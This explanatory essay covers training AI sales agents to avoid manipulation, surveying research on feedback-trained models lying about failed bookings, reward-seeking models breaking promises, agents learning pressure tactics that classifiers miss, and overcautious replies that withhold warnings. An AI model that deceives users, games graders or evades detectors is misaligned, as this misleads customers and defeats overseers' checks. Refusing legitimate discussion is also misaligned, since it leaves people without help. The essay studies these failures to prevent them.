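In the classic demonstration, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with a small Llama model that already had safety training. Simulated users gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the researchers retrained the model on those ratings, and the cycle repeated. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. For example, when a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that the booking had gone through, because they gave bad ratings when it mentioned the error.

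In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. The researchers made only 2 per cent of these users willing to reward the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, and gave this group backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the backgrounds didn't describe the users as gullible, so it could evidently use other cues.

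Two safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this barely reduced the harmful behaviour. It did improve the models' scores on safety tests, which made them look safer than they were. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking task, once the model stopped lying about bookings, it began talking people out of travelling, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

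The users were simulated, and the researchers chose situations in which bad behaviour would earn good ratings. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, showed the same pattern, but the study can't establish how often it occurs in commercial training. A milder version occurred in a commercial product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had probably weakened the reward that limited flattery.

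### Learning to please the grader

A capable model can learn to work out what its grader rewards and then supply it, which is a more general strategy than a trick that works on certain users. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to spot because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to an honest one as long as the grader rewards honesty.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in an RL run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy was taught that graders reward finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other was taught the reverse. Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

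| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward finishing | Broke it, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke the promise nearly as often before it had seen any documents, so the fall to 9 per cent is the striking result. Its honesty seems to have depended on whether honesty appeared to benefit it. These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used.

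RL doesn't always have this effect. For a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, and did not find it. One attempt on a different model doesn't overturn the finding for o3, but it leaves open which features of training matter.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a partial answer. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, sufficiently varied training also made reward-seeking dominant, even when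 it was very rare at the start.

If the prediction holds for commercial agents, an agent trained on sales, refunds and scheduling together may be more likely to learn to threaten people whenever it expects a grader to count only payments than to learn a fixed habit of threatening them. Højmark and colleagues warn that punishing a reward-seeking model may only change its beliefs about what graders reward in that setting. A developer could use their method to check for this. It would teach one copy of its agent that graders reward renewals and another that they reward honesty, then compare how often each copy keeps asking once a customer has refused.

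### Instructions and written principles

The easiest remedy is a system prompt, the text a business gives a model before each conversation, which works at once and needs no training. It should name specific acts, as in "After a clear no, don't ask again", because a model told only to be respectful may still minimize, a tactic most people find fairly respectful. A system prompt made DeepSeek-V3.2 use some tactics less, but Yue and colleagues found the model highly sensitive to harmful prompts too, so a business can undo the protection by rewriting the text. Models also break such rules. The coercive agents in *Inter-Agent Influence* often did so by making things up.

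Training on written principles builds a rule against pressure into the model. In a common version, the model criticizes and revises its own replies using a principle, and the developer trains it on the revisions. Later, a model judges which of two replies better fits the principle, and the developer uses that judgement as the reward. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* stresses that a constitution is an input to training, not a description of how the finished model behaves. Somebody still has to check how each principle affected the model.

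The best evidence that written principles can change behaviour broadly comes from *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a paper by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI. The researchers wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction, and used a language model to turn them into realistic dilemmas in 12 fields, each with its own marking criteria. They replaced 5 per cent of a standard RL mixture with these dilemmas and compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The model trained on the dilemmas did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It improved by a statistically significant amount on 30 evaluations and declined significantly on three. In a separate run, training on health dilemmas alone improved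 results on 17 evaluations unrelated to health.

That breadth is encouraging, because nobody can write an example for every sales conversation. But the evaluations covered things like deception, reward hacking and health advice, so it is only a reasonable guess that the benefit would extend to minimization or repeated requests. The benefit may also depend on the model. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect that their training examples weren't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

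Comparing finished models is a poor way to judge a training method, because developers also differ in their data, model sizes and much else. In tests by Yue and colleagues, four of the five models with the best general ratings also had the highest manipulation scores. The exception was GPT-5.4, and the researchers suggest that its training, safety constraints or objectives may explain why it was capable but less manipulative. This is an inference, because the study did not change the training alone. Neither did *Inter-Agent Influence*, so it would also be an inference to credit written principles for the Claude models that almost never threatened anyone in that study.

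### A preference pair for minimization

A preference pair consists of two replies to the same message, one marked as better. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method, the developer adjusts the model to reduce a loss for each pair:

loss = −log σ(β(h − p))

Here h is the logarithm of how much more likely the honest reply has become since training began, and p is the same quantity for the pressured reply. The function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference between h and p. The loss falls as h rises relative to p, so training can reduce it through any feature that distinguishes the two replies. If every pressured reply is rude and every honest one is polite, the model may learn only to be polite, and it could still use minimization, which is a polite form of pressure.

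The two members of a good pair therefore differ in the tactic and in as little else as possible. Suppose an agent sells boiler cover on a 12-month contract, and a man writes that he is nervous about signing up and asks whether it is a big commitment.

| Rejected | Preferred |
|---|---|
| "It's normal to feel nervous, but it's just a bit of peace of mind for the winter, and you'll be glad you did it. Shall I set it up?" | "It's normal to feel nervous. It's 12 months at £22 a month, and you can leave free for 14 days. After that, leaving costs £60. Shall I set it up?" |

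Both replies are warm, about equally long, and end with the same request, so training on the pair doesn't reward the model for becoming colder or wordier, or for never asking for a sale. The rejected reply fails the test for minimization because it would sound absurd next to the £60 fee. A developer would need many such pairs, with different products and personalities. In some, the commitment should actually be trivial, so that "it's only a formality" is the preferred answer.

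Developers can produce many of these pairs with little effort by collecting several of the model's own replies to a message and sorting them by the tests for each tactic. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives evidence that a model's own output can be useful training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open models, with about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor for each attempt. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and 74 per cent of their methods used text that the small model had written. Against power-seeking, 95 per cent of the methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO. Against jailbreaks and overconfident answers, the agents switched from imitation to preference optimization once it performed better.

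For all ten failures, the top method improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also reduced bad behaviour in nearly all conversations with an automated auditor, which lasted up to five turns, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The improved version scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released model.

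None of the ten failures was pressure itself. The closest to false evidence were deception (stating something the model knows to be false) and hallucination (making claims its source doesn't support). Good public tests exist for these two, but not yet for minimization or repeated requests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements survive extensive RL on other tasks, which a sales agent would go through if its company kept rewarding it for sales.

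### When a detector sets the penalty

A developer can also have a classifier read each training conversation and subtract points when it flags pressure. This may teach the agent to use forms of pressure that the classifier misses. In the next table, an agent is selling something whose price won't change, except in the third row, where it will. The gains in sales and the flagging rates are invented, and the last two columns show the gain minus the expected penalty.

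| What the agent says | Gain in sales | Chance of a flag | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This price ends at noon." (false) | 0.20 + 0.10 | 90% | −0.60 | −2.40 |
| "I can't promise it'll still be this price later." (a misleading hint) | 0.20 | 10% | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| "The price goes up on 1 June." (true) | 0.20 | 40% | −0.20 | −1.00 |
| Nothing about the price changing | 0 | 1% | −0.01 | −0.03 |

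With a penalty of 1, the misleading hint scores best, so training would replace the outright lie with the hint. The company would see far fewer flags and might think it had solved the problem. With a penalty of 3, saying nothing scores best, but the agent would also learn to withhold a true and useful deadline.

Williams and colleagues saw this kind of substitution when, after filtering, a model discouraged users instead of lying to them about bookings. Simulations by Pi and colleagues give another reason to expect it. Malicious assistants that planned before speaking got lower manipulation scores from the detector than those that didn't, but simulated users went along with them more often. A penalty based on that detector would have favoured the more effective manipulators.

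*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor can work well early in training but miss cheating later. The paper's method, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from a flagged attempt to a separate set of parameters instead of penalizing the attempt. The developer deletes those parameters after training, which can also remove cheating that the monitor missed, presumably because the model learns similar tricks in the same parameters. So far the method has worked on small models with simple monitors. Nobody seems to have tried it on pressure, where telling a bad conversation from a good one is harder.

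A developer that uses a detector in training should hold a second one out of training. If flags from the training detector fall while flags from the held-out detector stay level, the agent has probably learned to evade the first. The held-out detector should use a different codebook or a different kind of evidence, such as the company's records, because two models with the same instructions will probably miss the same things. It also becomes less useful each time the developer uses it to choose between versions. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by using their held-out test to pick a method and then judging that method with audits they had not used to choose it.

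They also found that improvements on a single benchmark did not generalize. Their agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks at once, and the overall score was a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. A company could combine separate scores for lies, threats, minimization and repeated requests in the same way, so that an agent couldn't make up for more minimization by telling fewer lies.

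Developers can also make mistakes when training the detector. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded an auditing model for finding alarming behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by including models with nothing to find. When these harmless cases made up half of the training, the auditor's score for avoiding false alarms stayed above 99 out of 100.

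A random sample of conversations may miss pressure aimed at a few people. If an agent pressures only the most susceptible 2 per cent of its customers, there is a 13 per cent chance that a sample of 100 conversations includes none with those customers (0.98 to the power of 100). When Williams and colleagues trained models with 2 per cent susceptible users, the models' scores on general tests for flattery and toxicity did not change. Developers should therefore include many susceptible users in their simulations and test the agent on the kinds of conversation it had in training.

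Studies with people are still necessary because an agent can exploit quirks in a simulated customer as easily as quirks in a detector. A developer could pay volunteers to make decisions with the old and new versions of the agent, then explain the full terms a week later and ask whether they would choose the same. If the detector flags the new version less often but just as many volunteers change their minds, the training has probably changed the agent's wording more than its effect.

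### Rewarding the right agreement

The most direct remedy is to stop rewarding the model every time someone says yes. The phone-insurance agents show how much the details of the reward matter. Out of 1,000 customers, half of whom need cover, the agent that asks about existing cover sells 300 policies to people who need them and 45 to people who don't. The agent that uses pressure sells 400 and 200 to the same two groups.

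| Reward | Agent that asks about cover | Agent that uses pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for every sale | 345 | 600 |
| 1 for a sale to someone who needs it, 0 for any other | 300 | 400 |
| 1 for a sale to someone who needs it, −1 for any other | 255 | 200 |

If training only cancels the reward for mistaken sales, as a company does when it takes back commission on a refunded policy, an agent that uses pressure still earns more than an honest one. This is because pressure also sells more policies to people who need them. With these numbers, a mistaken sale has to reduce the agent's total reward by at least about 0.65 of what a good sale adds (100/155) before the honest agent earns more.

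There is hardly any direct evidence on training a sales agent this way. Jagadeesh and colleagues come closest, since their marking criteria reward what a good answer should contain, whether or not the user would like it. In simulation, a developer can write the customer's needs into the script and calculate the reward exactly. With real customers, the developer has to rely on signs such as complaints and early cancellations, which arrive late and can create bad incentives. For example, an agent that is penalized for cancellations could avoid the penalty by making it harder to cancel.

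Even a perfect version of this reward would not eliminate all pressure. An agent that lies to a woman who needs insurance still earns the full point, because the outcome was right. The reward therefore has to be combined with rules about conduct that deduct points for a lie even when it leads to a good sale.

### Training that goes too far

An agent can avoid every pressure tactic by never saying anything unwelcome. It would score well on a count of tactics, but it would fail customers who need a warning and principals who need someone to bargain for them. Detectors can make the same mistake of treating frankness as pressure. The wardens that Wachowiak and colleagues tested, for example, treated frank advice about job candidates as steering.

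Preference pairs can teach this boundary too, if the preferred reply is sometimes the firmer one:

| Situation | Too cautious, so rejected | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| A traveller says she'll get her visa at the airport, but that country doesn't issue them there | "It's entirely up to you. You may want to look at the entry rules." | "You can't get this visa at the airport, so the airline won't let you board. Your ticket isn't refundable." |
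| A buyer offers £640 for a bicycle that the seller won't sell for less than £700 | "I don't want to pressure you, so I'll see if she can manage that." | "£640 is too low. My client is asking for £740." |
| A man who refused a phone upgrade in March asks about it in May | "You've already said no, so I can't discuss it." | "It's still £29 a month. Would you like the full terms?" |

The visa warning may frighten the traveller, but it is true, and the agent didn't invent the rule to win an argument. If the training data contains only examples of excessive pressure, the model may learn to treat giving bad news as misconduct. Jagadeesh and colleagues tried to avoid a similar problem by writing dilemmas that neither generic helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would solve. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model refuse harmless requests more often.

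A developer should therefore report two rates for each new version: how often it uses pressure, and how often it leaves out a needed warning or gives up a fair position it should have held. If the first rate falls from 4 per cent to 1 per cent while the second rises from 3 per cent to 20 per cent, many customers will be worse off, including some who learn only at the airport about a problem the model should have warned them of.
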